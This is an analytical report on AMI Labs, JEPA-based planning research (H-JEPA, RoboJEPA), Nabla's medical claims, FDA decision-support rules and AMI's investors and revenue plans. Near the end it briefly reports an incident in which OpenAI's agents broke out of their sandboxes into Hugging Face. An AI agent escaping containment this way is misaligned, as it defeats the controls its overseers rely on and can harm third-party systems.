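A safety rule might not help. LeCun's design adds guardrail costs, penalties for predicted states that break a rule. If a rule barred the cart from going as far as x = 3, the planner would still choose A, because the predictor places the cart at (1, 1).

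Robots can often recover from such mistakes because they carry out the first part of a plan, check the result and plan again. The cart, for example, could drive back from (3, 1). But a patient can't undo taking a drug, so a medical planner's first prediction would have to be right much more often.

Searching through more actions can also lead to worse choices. The planner picks the action with the best predicted result, so the more actions it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor has badly overrated. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a proposal for faster planning with AMI's layered model, lists this among the existing method's problems. The search can reach situations unlike the training data, where the predictor is unreliable, or get stuck on a poor plan.

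### What H-JEPA and RoboJEPA can do

The layered model in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) has a separate encoder and predictor at each level. Each step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. Each level's first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below, and the bottom level produces the robot's movements.

The biggest improvement came in the simulated maze, Visual AntMaze.

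| Levels | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 39.3% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 63.3% | 7.7 |

The drop from three levels to four may be chance, but the rise from one to three clearly isn't.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why the extra levels helped. With one level, the calculated distance to the goal hardly changed until the robot was close, which gave the planner little guidance. At the higher levels, the distance fell steadily along the corridors. This better measure was not enough by itself, because a planner that used it without subgoals succeeded only about 22% of the time with the three-level model. Subgoals without separate summaries at each level worked a little over half as well as the full design.

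The method did badly with three levels in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were short and the researchers could use only 58% as much training data as for one level. Short or interrupted patient records might cause similar trouble. The researchers used videos of real robots only to compare the model's planned movements with those of a human operator, and they name a test on a physical robot as a next step.

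A second JEPA project, RoboJEPA, has already reached that stage, though it is not AMI's. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as part of the company's work, but *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) lists affiliations with Meta's FAIR and institutions in Montreal. One co-author, Mahmoud Assran, has joined AMI, according to French Tech Journal.

Zholus and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They then gave a real robot arm a picture of the result they wanted and let the model plan the movements. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one, and 27% of attempts to pick one up and put it somewhere else. Another model, which took written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up and move an object but failed every attempt to lift one. The researchers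 warn against comparing the two directly because they were also trained differently.

The main finding was that prediction error falls predictably as training uses more computing power. This would let AMI estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. It is unclear whether the same would hold for models of patients, because robot recordings show exactly which action the machine took, whereas a medical record may list tablets that the patient stopped taking a week ago.

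### Deterministic and auditable decisions

A JEPA predictor can be deterministic. RoboJEPA's always gives the same prediction for the same input. But its planner searches partly at random. It tries many sequences of actions, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats. H-JEPA also starts from random sequences, then improves them step by step. Two runs could therefore end in different choices unless the developers fixed the random numbers in advance.

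Determinism is a weak reason to prefer world models, because an LLM at zero temperature can be nearly as repeatable if the software and hardware stay the same.

A world model might be more stable than an LLM, which may answer differently if someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. A world model that took laboratory values as its input would not have this problem, but the wording could matter again if Nabla used an LLM to extract those values from a conversation. Nabla could test this fairly easily by giving the whole system several differently worded versions of the same visit.

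Auditing is harder. A log of the cart's decision would be easy to read because its state is just two numbers with known meanings, but RoboJEPA describes one low-resolution camera image with nearly 500,000 unlabeled numbers. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, lists this as a drawback of the JEPA approach, which produces no readable picture of its predictions. Other software can't interpret them without special training either.

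Researchers can train a second model to translate the states. Zhang and colleagues recovered the robot's position this way, and Zholus and colleagues turned predictions into video. But the predictor produced only every fourth frame, so the video model had to make up the rest. A doctor who relied on such a translation would need to know which parts came from the prediction.

An LLM system can already give its reasons in words, quote the passage it used from the medical record, and keep a log of its actions. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a doctor can check the quotation. A JEPA planner can list the options it rejected and their scores, which is also useful if someone can interpret the scores. Only a test with doctors can answer the important clinical question of whether seeing either kind of information helps them catch more wrong decisions.

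### "What-if" simulation

This is the most promising of Nabla's claims, because LeCun's design is meant to predict the results of actions. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives treating patients as one possible use. *Medical World Model* (2026), a review, similarly argues that doctors need to compare how a patient would do under different treatments, while most medical AI only classifies patients or forecasts what will happen to them.

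Cause and effect are hard to learn from medical records. A robot can try thousands of movements at random and record what happens, but a hospital cannot give out drugs at random. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A model trained to predict what comes next could learn that death follows these drugs and advise against them even when they help. JEPA predicts abstract states instead of words, but that does not solve this problem.

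LLMs have the same problem. Weisenthal (2025) argues in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that a system can't learn to choose treatments just by imitating what people write, and needs evidence from experiments or careful observation. But he also discusses how developers might train an LLM-based system to choose treatments, so the evidence may matter more than the architecture.

Simulation does not require a JEPA either. A system that shares the review's name, *Medical World Model*, uses one group of models to propose treatments and another to generate images of how a tumour might grow or shrink under each treatment. The second group are generative models, the kind LeCun tells researchers to abandon. General-purpose LLMs can also describe and compare the likely results of several treatments, or run a specialised simulator and use its results. LeCun's claim that LLM agents cannot consider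 consequences is therefore too strong, though he may be right that they do it less reliably than a good world model would.

A medical planner also needs a goal. RoboJEPA's goal is a picture of the finished task, but no picture can show the right outcome for a patient who must choose between living longer and having fewer side effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting the top level of H-JEPA to language so that people could describe goals in words. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each goal, and patients would disagree.

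### Continuous signals such as vital signs

LeCun designed JEPA to ignore unpredictable detail in data like this. H-JEPA did so in one simulated environment, where a distracting dot moved around and sometimes jumped at random. Its higher levels retained the position of the relevant object but not the dot's.

In medicine, however, a sudden, unpredictable event may be the important one. A brief irregular heartbeat looks a lot like the jumping dot, and a higher level might discard it for the same reason. The lower levels keep more detail, so Nabla could connect an alarm to them, but Nabla would have to know in advance what the alarm should detect.

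Zhang and colleagues ran into a more serious version of this problem with the real robot videos. The background was easier to predict than the robot arm, so the model represented the background but not the arm, and its planning score fell to zero. They fixed this by also training the model to identify which action had led from one state to the next. A medical model might similarly learn a patient's age and long-term illnesses, which hardly change, and miss the effect of today's treatment. The same fix might work, but only if the records accurately showed the patient's treatment.

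Many current LLMs accept images and sound as well as text, and specialised AI has analysed scans and heart tracings for years. LeBrun himself told Forbes that existing technology was good at finding patterns in X-rays, which weakens Nabla's claim for imaging. To be worth the effort, a world model would have to outperform both chatbots and these specialised systems.

### What the FDA would require

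"FDA-certifiable" is not an official category, because the FDA clears or approves medical devices and does not certify them. Some software is not a device at all. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that help clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on who qualifies. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
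2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance applies the same test to simple rules, statistical models and generative AI (Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, *FDA CDS Guidance*, 2026), so using AMI's architecture wouldn't exempt Nabla. The table gives the probable status of four things Nabla's software might do.

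| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a note from the conversation | Not a device |
| Suggests a test to a doctor, with the facts and guideline behind it | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Predicts deterioration from a continuous heart signal | Device |
| Chooses a drug and orders it with no doctor's review | Device |

The first answer is less certain for more ambitious note-taking software. The FDA has described documentation help as administrative, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is still unclear how the agency views the full range of such tools.

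Two of Nabla's claims conflict. If its world model handled continuous signals, it would fail the first condition and need the FDA's permission. It might also fail the fourth, because a doctor cannot check the basis for a recommendation that rests on half a million unlabelled numbers. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect device rules to apply if their software interprets signals or its logic is hidden.

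The January guidance relaxed one rule, which could help a planner because planners normally produce a single best action. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software just because it makes one recommendation instead of several, as long as it meets the other conditions.

If the product is a device, Nabla would have to state its exact intended use, and the evidence required would depend on the risk. The easiest route is to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. An agent that chose and ordered treatment would probably have no such predecessor. Without one, it would need either the FDA's route for new devices of low or moderate risk, or full approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Nabla could also ask the FDA to agree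 in advance to a plan for later updates, which would help if AMI were still changing the model.

More specific rules may follow. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be. An agent that ordered drugs by itself would rank high on both.

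Strictly speaking, a JEPA is not generative AI, but a product that combined one with an LLM would probably be covered. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, so the final rules are hard to predict. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

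### The reply from companies that use LLMs

The best reply to LeBrun and LeCun is that a clinical product does not have to trust its LLM with everything. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions, has sent them to medical journal pages millions of times so they can read the research themselves, according to *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors* by Sequoia Capital, an OpenEvidence investor. Jean-Claude Saghbini, whose company makes AI that talks to patients, told ReachMD that such systems already explain things to patients and check on them safely at scale, but stop short of diagnosis and treatment.

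The same approach could work for orders. An LLM could interpret the doctor's request, and ordinary software could check the dose and the patient's allergies against fixed rules before the order went through. The rules would be deterministic and far easier to audit than a JEPA state.

In a Utah pilot mentioned in On/Offcall's newsletter, AI already prescribes medication autonomously. The pilot was under way by about the time AMI launched, so it can't have depended on AMI's technology. A pilot doesn't prove that the practice is safe, and an emergency physician in the same newsletter objects that "A refill isn't always just a refill." The newsletter also cites a Nature Medicine study in which LLMs performed much worse when members of the public used them as medical assistants.

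An LLM with good checks is probably enough for the next tasks on Nabla's list, such as billing codes and routine orders. LeBrun and LeCun have a stronger case for using world models in decisions whose effects unfold over months, such as treating someone with several illnesses whose drugs affect one another. Nobody could write a fixed rule for every combination, so a model that accurately predicted the results would be very valuable.

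### No medical results yet

Neither AMI nor Nabla appears to have published a medical result from a world model. H-JEPA and RoboJEPA contain none, and French Tech Journal's October 2026 roundup of related research covers robotics, finance and driving. Groll and colleagues cite clinical results only for Nabla's existing assistant, which uses LLMs. LeCun's April lecture included slides on JEPA in biology and medicine, but he ended it by asking whether the approach could model human cells, organs and bodies, so he evidently considers that an open question.

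LeBrun told Forbes in January 2026 that it would take "about one year" to get the first things Nabla could use in its product. That year is nearly over, but the first use could be modest and involve no clinical decisions.

Nabla could begin testing a world model without any risk to patients by running it silently beside its assistant, having it predict each patient's next test results, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Good predictions would be encouraging, but they would mostly concern the treatments doctors had chosen. To find out whether patients do better when doctors follow the model's advice, Nabla would need a randomised trial, like the one at UCLA Health that tested its scribe. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2026), Suchi Saria, who founded the clinical AI company Bayesian Health, similarly called good results on past data only a starting point.

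## What the appointment says about AMI's commercial direction

Many people expected AMI to start with medicine because LeBrun came from Nabla, a healthcare company that is also AMI's first partner. Most of what AMI has done since suggests that industrial uses matter at least as much. His appointment makes more sense if LeCun wanted an experienced founder he already trusted, and the healthcare connection was a result of choosing him.

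LeCun has said much more about why he did not want to be chief executive than about why he chose LeBrun. He may have chosen him because AMI meant to put healthcare first, because it wanted someone who had built and sold AI companies, whatever the industry, or because he wanted a former colleague he could rely on. More than one of these reasons could apply.

### The case for each explanation

LeBrun's own account supports the healthcare explanation. TechCrunch noted in January 2026 that he had told Forbes a big reason he took the job was the chance to apply world models to healthcare. Nabla also gives AMI a product already in use at more than 190 healthcare organisations, a reach that would take years to build. Fortune wrote in December 2025 that the partnership provided "immediate applications" for AMI's technology. That was too optimistic, since neither company appears to have published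 a medical result a year later, but the partnership did give AMI, which had no customers, one that wanted its first models.

However, LeCun may have offered LeBrun the job for a different reason than the one that led LeBrun to accept it. The partnership's exclusivity is also slight evidence against this explanation, because a company that expected to earn most of its money from medicine would be unlikely to promise exclusive access to one fairly small supplier, unless the promise covered only a narrow part of the field.

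AMI may have chosen LeBrun because it wanted an experienced founder. He has worked on business chatbots, programmers' tools and then healthcare, a field that was new to him. AMI may need that range because it wants to supply industries its researchers have never worked in.

His record is weaker evidence that he can make AMI a large, profitable business. He sold his first two companies to bigger ones, and when Nabla wanted to increase sales, it hired Brian Manning, who had a sales background, as chief executive. If AMI had wanted quick sales in December 2025, it would probably have looked for someone like Manning.

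LeCun had reason to trust LeBrun, who had worked under him at FAIR. He had also invested in Nabla and encouraged its founders when they hesitated. Nabla announced the appointment three days after AMI's official founding date, which left no time to search for a chief executive after the company existed. LeCun had just left an employer whose managers he resented, so he had good reason to want a chief executive who understood research and would not try to direct it.

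LeBrun was one of the few people who had both worked closely with LeCun's laboratory and started several companies. Trust alone would not have singled him out, since LeCun must have trusted dozens of people at Meta after twelve years there. Laurent Solly, who became AMI's chief operating officer, had far more experience of running a large organisation, but he had not founded a technology company.

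### Who paid for AMI, and what they may want

AMI raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money and about $4.5 billion after it. This was nearly 80% more than the €500 million AMI had planned in December to raise. According to Tech Europe, LeCun said the people involved called it a "coconut" round instead of a "seed" round, the usual term for a young company's first funding round.

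AMI had about a dozen employees and no revenue when it announced the funding, which came to roughly $86 million per employee, according to TechBriefly (2026). Without sales to judge, the investors were betting on LeCun's research and on the people he could attract.

Nabla's later figure of more than $1.2 billion could include money that AMI raised after March. It could also be a currency mistake, because someone who read 1.03 billion as euros and converted it to dollars would get about $1.19 billion.

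Five investment firms led the round, but the industrial companies that joined them may reveal more about AMI's possible customers. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* names Toyota, Samsung, Nvidia and the Dassault family's industrial group. *AMI Labs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, adds several others and says that Toyota invested through its venture capital arm. The last column of the table is inferred from what each investor does.

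| Investor | Main business | What it may want from AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Ventures | Investment arm of the carmaker | Factory robots, and possibly vehicles that plan their own movements |
| Samsung | Electronics and computer chips | Better control of chip factories; assistants in phones and wearable devices |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI | A large user of its chips, and early knowledge of what world models need |
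| Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault | Aircraft and industrial design software | Simulation of machines, and planning of production or maintenance |
| Association Familiale Mulliez | Family group behind several French retail chains | Automation of warehouses and stock handling |
| Publicis Groupe | Advertising | Less obvious; perhaps only a financial return |

The table includes no healthcare companies. None of the best-known corporate backers is mainly a healthcare business, although some of the financial investors, including Nabla's investors Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, back medical startups.

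However, large companies often put small amounts into startups to follow a technology that might matter later, and many never become customers. Sacra's *Investors as Design Partners* treats AMI's industrial investors as potential design partners, companies that help shape a product by supplying data and trying early versions. This is Sacra's interpretation, and AMI does not appear to have announced such a role for any of them.

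A partnership with a manufacturer would be sensible for AMI. Suppose a factory's operators control an oven's temperature with a valve, and the factory's computers record the temperature every second and each movement of the valve. AMI could train a model on these records to predict how the temperature would change if the valve were opened by 5% or 10%. Planning software could then compare the predictions and recommend the better setting. At first the factory could leave the operators in charge and only check how often the predictions were right. AMI could not easily do this without a partner, because manufacturers rarely publish such records.

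This kind of work also suits AMI's methods better than medicine does, because the records show exactly how far the valve moved and the software can usually correct a small mistake a minute later. Industrial mistakes can be extremely dangerous too, but a company can start with equipment where mistakes do little harm.

Nvidia is both an investor in AMI and a competitor. It already offers Cosmos, a set of world models for robots and self-driving vehicles, and has named the robotics companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Skild AI as early users, according to Sacra's *NVIDIA Investor and Competitor to AMI*. AMI might want the same sort of companies as customers. Nvidia can support both approaches because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, so its investment is weak evidence that it expects AMI's design to win.

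### Nabla, G42 and perhaps Meta

AMI's second group of named partners came from Abu Dhabi. In October 2026, AMI signed memoranda of understanding with the technology group G42 and with Analog, a company G42 has invested in, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). The memoranda cover physical and industrial AI, meaning AI for machines and production rather than for text.

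A memorandum of understanding usually records what two companies hope to do together and leaves the binding terms for later contracts. AMI and G42 have announced no price, product or delivery date. Their deal is therefore good evidence of the direction AMI wants to take, but it does little to show that anyone has agreed to pay for its technology.

AMI already had money from Abu Dhabi. Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund* reports that AMI was one of the first six investments of a $100 million fund set up by the investment firm Shorooq and the AI company Presight, which G42 controls. The fund's stake must be small, because even the full $100 million would have bought only about 2% of AMI, and an even split among the six startups would have bought less than 0.4%. Still, the fund probably made it easier for AMI and G42 to start talking.

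Nabla and G42 both had ties to AMI before they became its partners, though Nabla's were much closer. A contract with a company that had no such ties would be stronger evidence of outside demand.

Meta might have been a third partner. LeCun says he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", partly because other companies could share the cost. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg replied that they could work together. *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, an interview from the time of the launch, reports that Meta had not invested in AMI but the two were discussing a collaboration. One idea was to use AMI's models in the assistant in Meta's smart glasses.

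LeCun had already suggested that Meta could be AMI's first client, which would have fitted AMI's plan to sell into the wearable devices market. But neither company appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. Meta also develops its own world models, so it may prefer not to depend on a former employee for them.

In July 2026 LeBrun told TechCrunch that AMI was also seeking partners in Asia. The company has an office in Singapore, and its investors include Temasek, the Singaporean state investment company; the internet company Sea; Samsung; and Toyota's venture arm. Asia also has many of the world's largest makers of cars, electronics and robots, so the search is easier to explain if AMI means to sell to industry. Few European or American healthcare rules would apply there, and LeBrun's contacts at American hospitals would help little.

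In the same interview he avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. This is partly a scientific preference, since LeCun has long disliked the term. It is also good salesmanship, because a manufacturer can test whether software reduces the number of faulty parts but has no agreed way to test a claim about general intelligence.

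Most of AMI's publicly known hires are in research, including RoboJEPA co-author Mahmoud Assran. On the business side, one of AMI's chiefs of staff works on industrial partnerships. One post is weak evidence of the company's commercial direction, and AMI may need fewer people for healthcare because LeBrun already knows that market.

### How AMI could earn money

AMI could charge for its work in several ways, and has confirmed only some of them.

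| Source of income | How it would work | What AMI has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | A company pays to use AMI's technology in its products or factories | Planned, without prices |
| Joint development | A company helps pay for research and supplies data or machines | LeCun has spoken of sharing costs, without giving terms |
| Self-hosted models | A customer runs AMI's software on its own computers | No announced product |
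| Paid online access | A customer sends data to AMI's servers and pays according to use | No announced product |

AMI's plan to license technology to industrial partners dates from January 2026, when its website opened and TechCrunch reported the plan. Sacra's *AMI Focuses on Industrial and Defense Stacks* describes AMI as already planning to work through partners and provide adaptable software that customers host themselves. Self-hosting would be one way to deliver a licensed model. Sacra expects AMI to build complete systems for a few difficult markets that connect sensors, planning software, safety controls and operator screens.

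Self-hosting would suit factories better than paid online access. A robot arm may have to react within a fraction of a second, and a factory has to keep running when its internet connection fails. Manufacturers also dislike sending out data that could reveal how they make their products. Hospitals have similar worries about patients' records, so AMI might be able to use some of the same software for hospitals and factories.

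The disadvantage is that every installation takes work, since a model connected to one factory's ovens still has to be connected to the next factory's. A company that does this for each customer can end up as a consultancy with expensive researchers. Online access is much easier to expand. LeBrun has experience with both approaches. At VirtuOz, staff prepared answers for each client, while at Wit.ai, thousands of developers taught the system their own commands.

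Joint development could bring in money earliest, because a partner can pay for research before a product is finished. It would also give AMI the data it needs. But the partner would normally want something in return, such as exclusive use in its industry. If AMI granted exclusivity to one carmaker, it could not sell the same system to another. AMI has already made one such promise to Nabla, and a few more could leave it with little to sell.

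LeCun argues that AI is too powerful for any one private company to control, and he plans to release open-source technology. That makes licensing harder too, because customers would have less reason to pay for a model they could download for free. AMI could still charge for its newest models, for versions adapted to a particular machine, or for support, as other companies with open-source software do. But Nabla's first access would be worth little if AMI published the same model a month later, so the two companies must have some understanding about timing.

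AMI could also be sold. Its competitor World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, signed a definitive agreement in September 2026 to become part of the chipmaker AMD. According to World Labs (2026), the two companies had worked together since 2025, at first to make World Labs' models train and run efficiently on AMD's chips. Li will be AMD's chief scientist, and the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026.

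LeBrun has sold two companies, but a sale of AMI seems unlikely for now. LeCun left a senior post at one technology giant to pursue his research independently, the founders appear to have kept control, and few buyers could pay well over $4.5 billion. Still, the World Labs deal gives investors some hope of getting their money back even if AMI's products take a long time.

### How long research will come before revenue

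When AMI launched in March 2026, LeBrun told TechCrunch that it was starting with fundamental research and could take years to move from theory to commercial use. He contrasted it with a typical applied AI startup, which might release a product in three months and have revenue in six. He was unusually frank about the timeline for a chief executive who had just raised a billion dollars, though his investors presumably already knew it.

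Some press accounts estimate that AMI is about five years from a saleable product, but AMI has published no schedule to support that figure. It also seems to conflict with LeBrun's estimate in January 2026 that Nabla would have something to use in about a year. Both estimates could be right if they refer to different things. Nabla might add a small feature based on an early model in 2027 without paying much for it, while a general model that a manufacturer could buy and install might well take until 2031.

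Five years is therefore a reasonable guess for when AMI will have a mature product, but a poor guess for when it will first earn revenue, because a partner could pay for joint development at any time. AMI may already be receiving money from Nabla or another company without having announced it.

How long AMI can wait depends on how much it spends, which is not public. If it spent $200 million a year, the March funding would last about five years. Training larger models could easily raise that to $500 million a year, and the money would then last about two years. The results with RoboJEPA suggest that more computing power would produce better predictions, so AMI's researchers will have a good argument for spending faster.

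LeBrun would then have to find revenue or new investors sooner than he had planned. He has raised money for three earlier companies, which may be as useful to AMI over the next few years as his experience selling software.

### Why AMI says so little about its products

In September 2026 TechCrunch complained that world model companies were keeping too many secrets about how they would make money. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, said at the All In conference that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans in public.

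Alex de Vigan runs Physicl, which supplies data to companies in the field, but even he was largely unaware of what they would eventually use it for. According to the article, the companies are hiding from competitors. It calls this a "dark forest scenario", after a science fiction idea in which civilisations stay silent because anyone who hears them may attack.

That is probably part of the reason. If AMI announced that it had found a profitable use for world models in, say, chip factories, Nvidia and Google DeepMind could put far more people on the problem within weeks. In March LeBrun predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that companies would adopt the label to raise money, so he expected imitators from the start.

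AMI may have less to hide than the article assumes. Rabbat's answer is also what one would expect from a company that has not yet decided what to sell. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, and it can learn from all three before it commits. It also publishes its research, so a competitor can read how H-JEPA works and could try to build on it. That would be strange to allow if AMI were mainly worried about being copied.

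World Labs may have had another reason for its silence, since it was almost certainly negotiating with AMD when TechCrunch asked about its plans. Their agreement came eight days after the article. No similar explanation is known for AMI, although the G42 memoranda followed a month later.

Because AMI is secretive, potential customers cannot tell whether it is working on their problem, and outsiders have to judge its direction from the names of its investors and partners. Nabla's announcements are much more detailed than AMI's, which has probably made healthcare look more important to AMI than it is.

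### Which explanation fits best

The public record since the appointment gives only limited support to the idea that AMI chose LeBrun to put healthcare first. Its investor Shorooq listed the first applications as manufacturing, robotics, aerospace and biomedicine, in that order, according to Wamda's *Shorooq invests in AMI Labs as AI startup hits $3.5 billion valuation* (2026). AMI's website also puts healthcare last among the five fields it names. The order of a list may mean nothing, but the industrial investors, the G42 memoranda and the research on robots also suggest that healthcare does not come first.

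LeCun's most recent interviews fit this pattern. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) describes AMI as building world models for industry. The article is about LeCun's conversation with Forlini near AMI's New York office. Much of it concerned a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

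An industrial customer would find that attitude reassuring, since it treats safety as an engineering problem. But it is a weaker argument for buying from AMI than it may seem, because if better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in, companies can make LLM agents safer without replacing them with world models.

LeBrun's experience as a founder explains his appointment more than LeCun's trust in him does. He can raise money, set up offices and talk to customers in an industry he does not know, and AMI needed all of that within its first few months. Trust explains why LeCun could choose him so quickly and leave him to run the company. Neither fully explains the choice alone, because LeCun had other trusted colleagues and many founders have sold two companies.

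LeBrun wanted the job because of healthcare, which is also why AMI had a partner on the day his appointment became public. If Nabla gets a working model from AMI in 2027, doctors may use AMI's technology before any factory does, even if most of AMI's revenue eventually comes from factories.
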